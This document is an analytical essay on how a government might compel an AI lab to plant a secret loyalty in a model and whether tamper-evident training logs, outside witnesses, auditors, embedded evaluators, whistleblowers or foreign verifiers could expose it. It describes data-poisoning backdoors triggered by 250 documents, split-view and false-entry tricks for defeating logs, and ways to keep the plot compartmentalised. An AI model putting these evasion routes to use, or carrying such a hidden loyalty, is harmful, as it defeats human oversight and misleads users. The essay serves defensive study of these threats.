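Code reviewers see the script that loads the training data but rarely the data itself, so a lab has to rely on its data provenance log to know what a model learned from. Anyone with the right permissions can edit an ordinary log. Cryptographers have designed logs that reveal such edits, and a lab could keep its training records in one. A state that wanted to hide poisoned data would then have to get a false entry into the log or keep the data out of it, because editing the log later would leave a trace.

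### How a tamper-evident log works

A hash function turns any file into a number of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function. A lab can therefore log the hash of a dataset, and anyone who later gets a copy can check whether it is the dataset the lab recorded.

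In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so they have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Checking a long chain takes time, so large logs usually arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree instead. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root.

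The contract run from earlier serves as an example with four entries. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so the table uses a toy version. The hash of an entry is the remainder after dividing its number by 97. Combining two hashes means multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, adding the results, and again taking the remainder after dividing by 97.

| | Original log | Altered log |
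|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: the supplier delivered 42,000 contracts | 96 | 96 |
| Entry 2: a filter removed 1,500 | 45 | 45 |
| Entry 3: the engineer rewrote 550 (altered to 300) | 65 | 9 |
| Entry 4: the run used 40,500 | 51 | 51 |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 28 | 28 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 62 | 88 |
| Root | 6 | 39 |

Suppose the engineer rewrote 550 contracts, 250 of them to plant a loyalty, and somebody later changes the entry to 300. The root changes from 6 to 39, so anyone who wrote down the old root can tell that the log has changed. In the toy version, a forger could replace 550 with 453 without changing the root, because both numbers leave the same remainder. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute when the log uses SHA-256.

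A Merkle tree also keeps the checks short. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the lab gives an auditor the entry and the hashes 51 and 28, and the auditor calculates 62 and then the root, 6. In a log of a million entries, the same proof needs about 20 hashes. The lab can also prove that it has only added entries. If an auditor recorded the root, 28, when the log had two entries, the lab supplies 62 and the auditor checks that 28 and 62 combine to give the current root.

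*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out these methods for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Each log's operator regularly publishes a summary with the root, the number of entries and the time, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If the operator signs two summaries that contradict each other, anyone who has both can prove that something is wrong.

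### What the mathematics can't prove

An auditor wants to know whether anyone has changed old entries, whether the log lists everything the run used, and whether everything listed is harmless. The log's hash tree helps only with detecting changes to old entries, and only if someone the lab can't control has kept an earlier root. A lab that holds every copy of the log can alter an entry, rebuild the tree and sign the new root.

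Hashes can't show that a log is complete, because a training script may read a file that nobody logged. A lab can make this harder by having the training system create an entry whenever it loads data and refuse any file without one. But the people who maintain that system can add an exception. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fuller record that could include the weights, the batch of data and the random settings at every step of training, which would let an outsider rerun parts of the training to check the log. They warn that storing all this would probably create major bottlenecks. If a model had a trillion weights at two bytes each, saving it 100,000 times would take 200 petabytes. The hashes of those copies would fit into about three megabytes, but nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.

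A hash also doesn't show that a file is harmless, because it identifies the file equally reliably whether the contracts in it are poisoned or ordinary.

### How little data has to be missing

A very small gap in the log may be enough to hide an attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which random text followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise when there were 250 of these documents, but not when there were 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

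The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter models' training data. A log that covered 99.999% of that data could still omit about 1,500 such documents.

In fine-tuning, a form of post-training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Post-training datasets are often small enough for a lab to account for every file, so a complete log is more realistic there than for pre-training.

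Serving a government is a much more complex behaviour than producing gibberish, so training a model to do it may take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

Research since then suggests that an attacker may not need to leave anything out of the log. Inspecting data does not reliably reveal poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite a technique that gets poisoned datasets past filters even when the defenders know exactly what the attack is meant to achieve. An insider could log such a dataset under its real name, with a correct hash, and auditors who read it might still miss the poison.

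### What a state gains by compelling the people behind the log

A host state could order the person who writes the log entries to describe 250 poisoned contracts as part of the supplier's delivery. The state would not need to break the cryptography, because the log preserves whatever is entered, true or false. An auditor who knew that nobody could edit the log might trust the false description more than they should.

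If the state compelled the people who hold the signing key, it could keep two logs. The auditors would see one recording that the engineer rewrote 300 contracts, with the root 39, while the team running the training would see one recording 550, with the root 6. Both would carry valid signatures, and each could grow for years without contradicting itself. Security engineers call this a split view, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can use it to circumvent their auditing methods. Readers can detect a split view only by comparing the summaries they have received, and a gag order could forbid the staff to compare theirs with anyone else's.

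A state that obtained a copy of the key could also sign false summaries without the lab's knowledge. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas et al., 2015) points out that an attacker could defeat Certificate Transparency by stealing or coercing signatures from one company that issues certificates and two log operators. A foreign state would have to steal a lab's key or recruit somebody who can use it, but a host state might need only one order, because the people who can sign probably all work for the same company.

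### Witnesses outside the lab

The usual defence against a split view is to have outsiders, called witnesses, countersign the summaries. A witness receives each new summary with a proof that the log has only grown since the last summary the witness signed, and countersigns if the proof is correct. Readers reject any summary without enough countersignatures, even if the lab's own signature is valid. The lab can keep its data secret because the witnesses need only hashes.

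Suppose a log has ten witnesses and readers accept only versions that seven of them have countersigned. Two conflicting versions would need 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses refuse to do that, so a state that controls only three witnesses can't get both versions accepted. It can't block the log either, because the other seven witnesses are enough. In general, protecting a log against f corrupt witnesses takes 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 countersignatures. A sign-off panel needs only 2t + 1 members against t agents, but a log needs more witnesses because a corrupt one can sign both versions.

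If the state controls four of the ten witnesses, the defence fails. Those four sign both versions, the lab shows one version to three of the honest witnesses and the other to the remaining three, and each version collects seven countersignatures. An American lab with four American witnesses would therefore be vulnerable to its own government even if the other six lived abroad. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into geopolitical regions, such as Europe and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and requiring enough signatures from several regions. Witnesses whose governments are likely to cooperate should be in the same group, as in the earlier example of American, British and Japanese signers. It also matters who employs the witnesses and who supplies their software.

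Finding independent witnesses has been harder and slower than collecting many signatures. In 2015 Syta and colleagues built a prototype that gathered more than 8,000 countersignatures in under two seconds. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 purpose-built devices are running with trusted custodians around the world, partly to reduce the risk that someone coerces the team behind them. But a single Google team is still behind that network. The team also runs witnesses on Google's own servers, but in April 2026 transparency.dev listed only development and staging versions of those, with a production version in preparation.

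If a lab had witnesses countersign summaries of its log, a host state would find it harder to alter past entries. The government could order the lab to stop sending summaries, but the witnesses would notice that they had stopped. An order to the lab also couldn't make foreign witnesses sign a second version of the log. However, witnesses don't check what the entries contain, so they would countersign a log with a false description of the 250 contracts.

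### What happened with Certificate Transparency

In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and used its keys to create hundreds of false ones. Certificate Transparency, a system that records certificates in public logs, was a response to that attack. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two of these logs have accepted it, so an attacker who wants to impersonate a website to people using those browsers usually has to submit the false certificate to public logs first.

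Logs reveal a problem only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate company Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the infrastructure company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare missed them, even though it runs such logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), its system did not raise alerts for numerical addresses, and the company issued too many certificates for its staff to check the notices by hand. Cloudflare took up the problem only after Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

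A state was probably behind another case. In 2023, the administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service hosted in Germany, discovered that someone had been intercepting its users' traffic, possibly for six months. The interceptor had obtained valid certificates in the service's name but forgot to renew one, so users started getting warnings. The researchers who investigated believed the German authorities had made the two hosting companies set up the interception. When The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* appeared, neither the companies nor the government had explained what happened.

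Landau (2023), in *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, noted that the service could have discovered the false certificates by watching the public logs. He added that a more careful attacker could have used a certificate that was not in any log. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but most other programs, probably including most XMPP apps, do not check whether a certificate was logged.

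This suggests that an AI lab's log should control what the lab can use. Google already does something similar for software written in the Go programming language. The standard tool refuses to install a package unless its hash is in a public log, so the log would expose even a malicious version that Google published itself, according to agwa.name's *sourcespotter-authorize* (2026). A lab's servers could likewise refuse to load a model unless witnesses had countersigned its training record. This would make it difficult to swap in a secretly trained model, but it would not stop a model with a false record.

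Training data has no obvious equivalent of the website owner. Cloudflare knows which certificates it asked for, so it can recognise a false one. A lab's training log might list millions of files, and nobody would know that 250 of them don't belong. The lab would also keep most entries secret, so a stranger like Zhang could not come across them. Data suppliers could partly make up for this by sending the hashes of their deliveries straight to the witnesses. A state trying to disguise poisoned contracts as a delivery would then have to corrupt the supplier too.

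### What labs record now

Anthropic has published the most specific plan. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of comprehensive central records by January 2027, and AI would analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. AI could read far more entries than Cloudflare's staff did, and compare a data file with the request, the code change and the engineer's other work.

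The public goal does not mention a tamper-evident log or outside witnesses. Central records would hinder a rogue insider, who could no longer rely on teams keeping separate files that nobody compares. But they would also let a host state compel a single team to alter the records, change the AI's instructions or ignore its alerts. Anthropic has also begun to sign all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems. This has already caught one harmless error, but it protects the output of a finished model and would not show what the model was trained on.

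No leading lab appears to have said publicly that outsiders countersign its training records. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson describes a Plan A in which a company tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the finished model and prevents anyone from swapping it for another. Plan B omits the data tracking, and Plan C includes only the audits. Davidson suspected that the leading companies were still at Plan C in January 2026.

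Davidson expects that Plan B will eventually be inadequate. He thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because AI will speed up the engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies may have to rely on Plan B. He wants research now into whether defenders can succeed without complete records, because if they can't, companies may have to start building the record-keeping system long before the danger arrives. The attackers he considers are foreign hackers, insiders and misaligned AI. If the host state compelled the company itself, tamper-proof tracking would also need witnesses abroad.

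### Logs as later evidence

Even if a log doesn't prevent an attack, it can help people find out later what happened. If a lab discovers that a model is disloyal, it can use the records to look for the responsible data and identify other models trained on it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording every change to a dataset for this reason. They also want labs to record which model generated each piece of synthetic data, because a model can pass hidden traits to a related model through text that looks harmless. Without these records, the lab might have to distrust every model it had trained since the attack.

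The log can also identify the people involved. A foreign agent who enters a false description leaves a signed statement that investigators can compare with the supplier's own files. The host government may be able to block an investigation while it is in power, but governments change, and witnesses abroad would still have the log's old root hashes. An official who knows that the next government could read the record may hesitate to give the order. An employee forced to comply might want the record to survive.

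This only works if the lab keeps the data as well as the hashes. A government could order the lab to delete the 250 contracts, and the hashes would then prove that the files had existed but not what they contained. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies in several distant places, mainly to protect against accidents and attacks. Keeping one copy in another country would also make a deletion order harder to enforce, although the lab would have to trust that country with its data.

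A lab could preserve evidence of a secret order in the same way. It would add a hash of the document to the log, without revealing the contents, and witnesses would countersign the next summary as usual. Years later, anyone with the document could prove that it existed by the date of that summary. The lab's lawyers would first have to decide whether a gag order allows logging the hash.

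## Would auditors or staff expose it?

Tamper-evident records help only if somebody reads them, recognises what is wrong and tells people who can act. To expose a secret loyalty, someone must find it and report it, and a government can interfere with either step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit has a 50% chance of finding the loyalty, and auditors under government pressure have a 10% chance of making a finding public. The chance of exposure is then 5%. Tests that found the loyalty 90% of the time would raise this only to 9%, while auditors who published half of their findings would raise it to 25%. A lab that fears its own government may therefore gain more by protecting its auditors than by giving them better tests.

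### Who the auditors answer to

Internal auditors are employees, so companies often have them report to the board as well as to management. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and help choose the company's board. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These arrangements make it harder for an executive to suppress a finding.

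A secret government order can bypass auditors and staff. It would normally go to the company's in-house lawyers, who would decide who needs to know about it to comply. If they don't tell the auditors, the company can keep the training run outside the audit. If they do, the gag order that binds the engineer will probably bind the auditors too. It may also bind a board member who learns of the order.

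Hired auditors work for another firm, but they sign confidentiality agreements, and the lab usually chooses them, pays them and decides which systems and records they see. A government could therefore order the lab to hide one run from them, and might never need to contact them. If they came across the run anyway, the government could send their firm a separate order. It might also argue that the first order already covers them, because section 702 applies to a provider's agents as well as its employees.

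Changing who pays can make auditors more honest. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher. False reports fell sharply when the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. A lab could adopt all of these measures, but they would reduce only the lab's influence over the auditors. If the host state controlled the central fund, they would increase the state's influence.

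Audits work better against infiltration, because a foreign state can't legally silence an American auditor. It has to recruit the auditor or hope that the tests miss the loyalty.

### Yahoo's security team, 2015

In the spring of 2015, Yahoo installed software that searched all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters that American intelligence officials had supplied. The public learned of it in October 2016 from a Reuters report, which Fortune republished as *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016). The report's sources were two former employees and a third person who knew about the events.

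The demand reached Yahoo's legal team as a classified directive. Yahoo had fought an earlier surveillance demand in 2007 and lost. Marissa Mayer, the chief executive, and other executives decided to comply this time, partly because they expected to lose again. Mayer and the general counsel, Ron Bell, asked the company's email engineers to write the program and did not involve the security team. The program copied matching messages and stored them for remote retrieval.

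The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. When Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, learned that Mayer had authorised it, he resigned. He told his staff that executives had left him out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. When he announced in June that he had joined Facebook, he did not mention any problems at Yahoo.

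Yahoo disputed parts of the Reuters report and called it "misleading", according to WBUR's *Yahoo Scanned All Users' Incoming Emails For U.S. Government* (2016). The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam and child abuse images, under an order from the secret surveillance court. The accounts differ on how much new software Yahoo wrote.

The security team found the program quickly because nobody had told them about the directive. They were looking for intruders and had no reason to ignore what they saw. This is good evidence that a company can't easily hide a project from competent staff with wide access to its systems. A lab's security team might notice an unexplained training run or a large unlogged data transfer in the same way.

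Reporting went much worse. Staff passed the alarm up the company until it reached the people who had authorised the program, who had an explanation for it. The most senior person who objected left. Customers used the service for more than a year before they learned about the program, and they learned from anonymous sources, not through any internal procedure.

A government that studied this case would tell the head of security about the order from the start. A secret loyalty would also be harder to find than Yahoo's program, which ran on the company's servers and left a store of copied emails. After training, a loyalty exists only in the model's weights, and audits have so far had mixed success in finding hidden aims there.

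### What an outside reviewer can learn from a lab's documents

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. One of these reviews is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It was published in October 2026 and relied only on the company's internal report. The reviewers examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

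A reviewer who has only a lab's documents can thus spot weak arguments and evidence against the lab's own conclusion, but can't discover a training run that the documents omit. Anthropic's report claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which would presumably cover a secret loyalty, is low. It gives that claim less than a page in a section of more than 60 pages. Anthropic could have written the same passage if a government had ordered it to build in a loyalty and keep quiet.

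Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after the company commented. But a government could use such a veto without approaching the reviewer, by telling the lab to block the review.

Other reviews have been more thorough. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the unredacted report and asked Anthropic to confirm key assumptions through a checklist, but they could not publish the answers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive internal data. For the wider assessment behind it, METR also interviewed Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and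 say whether any important finding depended on the redacted material.

The right to disclose redactions lets readers know when they are seeing only part of the evidence, but they still can't check what was removed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said full disclosure would have revealed commercial secrets and helped others speed up their own development. A company under a secret order could give the same reasons, just as plausibly, for removing evidence of a loyalty.

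### Evaluators who work inside the lab

Anthropic plans to give outsiders much more access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators in the company, and OpenAI has said it will offer similar access. Embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They can also report incidents. But there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

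The consulting company Accenture was the first partner. Anthropic pays it directly and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

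Embedded evaluators would be in a similar position to Yahoo's security team. They could notice a closed project or an unexplained dataset, and ask several employees about it separately. Unlike Yahoo's team, they would not report only to the executives who might have approved it. Embedding evaluators would be a much better check on a rogue insider or a foreign agent than reading documents.

The host state could still silence them. METR is in California, so an American secrecy order could bind it and its staff. Accenture is based in Ireland, but US federal contracts brought in about 8% of its revenue in 2024. The US government could threaten those contracts, or classify a training run and admit only evaluators with security clearances.

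The public debate about evaluators' independence has mostly concerned independence from companies. In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that set minimum conditions for evaluators. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or tie their pay to their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already has trouble meeting the condition about other business, because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. But an evaluator could meet all these conditions and still have to obey a government.

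Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise defines independence by an evaluator's relationship with the company it evaluates. By 15 December, Anthropic intends to propose how governments can support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. To address the threat from the host state, the proposal would also have to protect evaluators from the government.

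Evaluators could prepare for a gag by stating in every report that nobody had restricted what they could see or publish. If the statement disappeared, readers would know something might be wrong. Technology companies have used this method, known as a warrant canary. Reddit stated in its report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter or other classified request for user information, and left the statement out of its next report. Readers could guess that Reddit had received such a request, but not what the government had asked for. American courts have not settled whether the government could force a company to keep publishing such a statement after it became false.

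### Audits required by law

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, so a lab can end it. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, so they won't be able to end the audits when they become inconvenient. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the law as the first of its kind in any American state.

The auditors will have no special protection against the federal government, however. Federal law overrides state law, so a valid federal secrecy order would override any reporting that Illinois required of an auditor. Audits are also annual, so a lab could train and release a tampered model in January and not face another audit until the following winter. And an auditor who checks whether a lab follows its own safety framework may have no reason to check a model for political loyalty, because the published frameworks concentrate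 on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

### Would an order to so many people leak?

A government that compels many people has to keep all of them quiet, and American intelligence agencies have several times failed. In January 2003 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, saw workers building a room, numbered 641A, that ordinary technicians could not enter in one of the company's San Francisco offices. Klein moved to that office later that year, and his new job included working on equipment connected to the room. He worked out from wiring diagrams and other documents that AT&T was copying internet traffic and sending the copy into the room for the National Security Agency (NSA).

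Klein retired in 2004 and kept the documents. He went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in January 2006, soon after the New York Times revealed that the NSA was spying on some Americans' communications without warrants. The public learned about the room that spring. The foundation sued AT&T, but in 2008 Congress gave telephone companies immunity for their help, and a judge dismissed the case the next year.

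Edward Snowden, who worked for NSA contractors, gave journalists a huge collection of classified documents in 2013. The documents revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. They also described PRISM, a programme that had obtained data from large technology companies since 2007. Congress ended the bulk collection of call records in 2015, but surveillance under PRISM continued.

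These leaks are a deterrent, since an official who orders a secret loyalty has to expect that somebody may talk. A leaker from an AI lab might also be easier to believe than Klein. Anyone who learned the phrase that activates a backdoor could publish it, and thousands of users could try it on the model the same day.

The leaks came slowly, though. Room 641A stayed secret for about three years, PRISM for nearly six and Yahoo's program for about a year and a half. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a newer model could replace a tampered one before anyone exposed the tampering.

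#### Grimes's model

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a formula for how long a conspiracy is likely to stay secret. Let N be the number of people who know the secret, and p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that the secret has come out after t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody exposes the secret in one year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the yearly risk of exposure, and the exponential adds up that risk over time.

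Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out: PRISM, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate, from PRISM, was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would almost certainly have come out within four years.

A plot inside a lab would be much smaller. Suppose 20 people know that a model has a secret loyalty. Grimes's formula makes a faked moon landing implausible, but at his lowest rate it gives this plot only a 0.008% chance of exposure per year, or 0.04% over five years.

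That result depends heavily on p. Critics object that Grimes assumed about 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole workforce, knew about PRISM, when far fewer probably did. If only 300 people knew, each must have been about 100 times as likely to expose it as Grimes estimated. The table shows how much this changes the result. The figures of 300 people for PRISM and 200 for Yahoo are guesses.

| Secret used to estimate p | Yearly chance that one person exposes it | Chance that a secret shared by 20 people comes out in five years |
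|---|---|---|
| PRISM, if 30,000 people knew | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| FBI forensic work, if 500 people knew | 0.025% | 2.4% |
| PRISM, if 300 people knew | 0.041% | 4% |
| Yahoo's program, if 200 people knew | 0.31% | 26% |

Even these higher rates come only from exposed secrets, so they overstate how likely people are to talk. Secrets can stay hidden for decades, as when the Swiss company Crypto AG sold rigged cipher machines while American and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Grimes also assumes that people act independently, although one resignation may encourage others to speak and one prosecution may frighten them all. Critics found that in his calculation, the chance that a secret has already come out can fall as group members die, which is impossible. The examples here keep the group the same size, so that mistake does not affect them.

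The model is too crude to predict when a lab's secret would leak, but it does show that leaks depend less on how many people carry out an order than on how many understand it.

#### Staff who don't know the purpose

During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge in Tennessee produced uranium for the atomic bomb. Most of them learned what their work was for only when the United States bombed Hiroshima, so they could not have revealed its purpose before then, however much they disliked secrecy.

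A government could similarly use a lab's compartments to divide up the work on a secret loyalty. One contractor might write conversations that portray a certain ministry favourably, and be told this was to correct an existing bias. Only the few people who designed the behaviour would need to know the conversations' real purpose. AI agents could shrink this group further by writing the examples and testing the result.

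Keeping staff uninformed also carries a risk for the government, because they may investigate what they notice. Yahoo's security team raised an alarm because nobody had told it about the program, and Klein worked out the purpose of a room he was not allowed to enter. Briefing more people would reduce this risk, but any of them might leak.

Snowden had wide access because he maintained the NSA's computer systems. After his leaks, the agency said it would cut its system administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work. A lab that restricted access to its training records for fear of spies would likewise lose some potential whistleblowers.

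### Does the law protect staff who speak?

Employees of AI companies do speak out about safety. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the commentator thezvi recounts that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and publicly criticised the company's safety culture. But revealing a classified order is riskier than criticising an employer, because an engineer who does so could also be prosecuted.

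California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI company employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer who prepares ordinary training data might not qualify. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper.

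SB 53 also covers only certain catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that quietly favours one politician might not count as one. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and officials who ordered a lab to build such a loyalty into its model would insist that the order was lawful. An older Californian law might help if the order were illegal, because it protects employees who report a suspected breach of any law to a government agency.

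The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more kinds of danger. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials, Congress or their own managers about AI-related violations of federal law, or about a company's failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety or national security. The bill would make it harder for a lab to fire them, but it would not allow them to publish classified information.

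The Espionage Act, under which prosecutors charged Snowden in 2013, makes no exception for leaks in the public interest. But since 1998, employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors have been able to legally take an urgent classified concern to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress. An engineer might be able to do this if their lab worked under contract for such an agency. It is much less clear that they could if the lab had merely received an order.

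Inspectors general belong to the same government that issued the order, and the president can dismiss most of them. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 at once. Congressional committees are more independent, especially when the opposition controls one, but their members can't freely publish what they learn either. A lab could at least tell its staff in advance which lawyers hold security clearances and which officials may lawfully hear a classified complaint. An engineer who receives an order would then not have to ask the managers who passed it on.

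## Would foreign or independent verification still hold?

American auditors, whistleblowers and inspectors general are subject to the same government that might have ordered a secret loyalty. A lab that fears its host state therefore needs an independent verifier that the state cannot compel, with access to the evidence and freedom to publish. No organisation plays this role for AI models yet. But governments have spent decades trying to check cipher machines, telephone equipment, encryption standards and nuclear plants that they had reason to distrust, and several of those attempts went wrong in ways that an AI verifier could repeat.

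### Five conditions for a verifier

A verifier that could expose a state's secret loyalty would have to meet five conditions:

- Reach: the suspected state can't control the verifier through law, ownership, money or pressure on its staff.
- Access: the verifier examines the model, the training data and the records directly, and doesn't rely on the lab's description of them.
- Competence: the verifier's staff can recognise tampering that an intelligence service has tried to disguise.
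- Publication: the verifier can announce what it finds without permission from the lab or any government.
- Removal: nobody can dismiss the verifier, or shut it out of one training run, without outsiders noticing.

Whether a verifier is independent depends on which state is suspected of tampering. A British institute is well placed to look for Chinese tampering, but less so for American or British tampering.

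### Crypto AG and its neutral address

Crypto AG, a company near Zug in Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on classified histories from both agencies. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names, and only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's role. The agencies weakened the encryption so they could read customers' messages. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from these machines. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept the company until 2018.

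Being based in neutral Switzerland helped Crypto AG sell its encryption machines. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, notes that companies in Switzerland benefit from the country's neutral image. Foreign intelligence services may want to use a Swiss company as cover for the same reason.

Swiss authorities tried to find out whether Crypto had rigged its machines. In 1979 the federal police consulted the army's signals experts, but it took them until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although they noticed that the circuits didn't match the manual. In 1994, after Iran had jailed one of Crypto's salesmen for nine months, the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any tampering, and the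 police gave up in 1995 without learning who owned Crypto.

From autumn 1993, Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had reliable information about the owners and the weak machines, and it began collecting the technical details it needed so that it could also read the messages. It kept all this from its ministers, even during the police investigation.

A lab could make a similar mistake by hiring an evaluator in Zurich or Singapore and assuming that its location made it independent. The lab would also need to know who owns and funds the evaluator. Even if the owners were honest, the evaluator's government could decide, as Swiss intelligence did, that it gains more from using the tampering than from exposing it. Using evaluators in several countries would make such a secret arrangement harder.

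Technical competence alone achieved little at Crypto. According to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, the engineer Peter Frutiger had worked out the secret and apparently fixed the weaknesses in machines he visited in Damascus. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and Crypto's chief executive fired Frutiger.

The Swiss government probably never received weak machines itself. GPDel considers it important that Swiss officials could examine the machines they bought and even influence their design, which they could do only because the manufacturer developed them in Switzerland.

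### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Britain arranged this kind of access to equipment from a foreign supplier. In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. The centre looks for weaknesses in the products Huawei sells to British telephone networks.

Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff. In 2013 Parliament's intelligence committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The National Security Adviser decided against this in a review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei employees could see all the equipment and code and talk to the design teams, while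 Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders.

The government thus accepted less independence in return for better access, and tried to make up for it with other safeguards. The staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. GCHQ took the lead in senior appointments and chaired a new oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Accountants from Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering.

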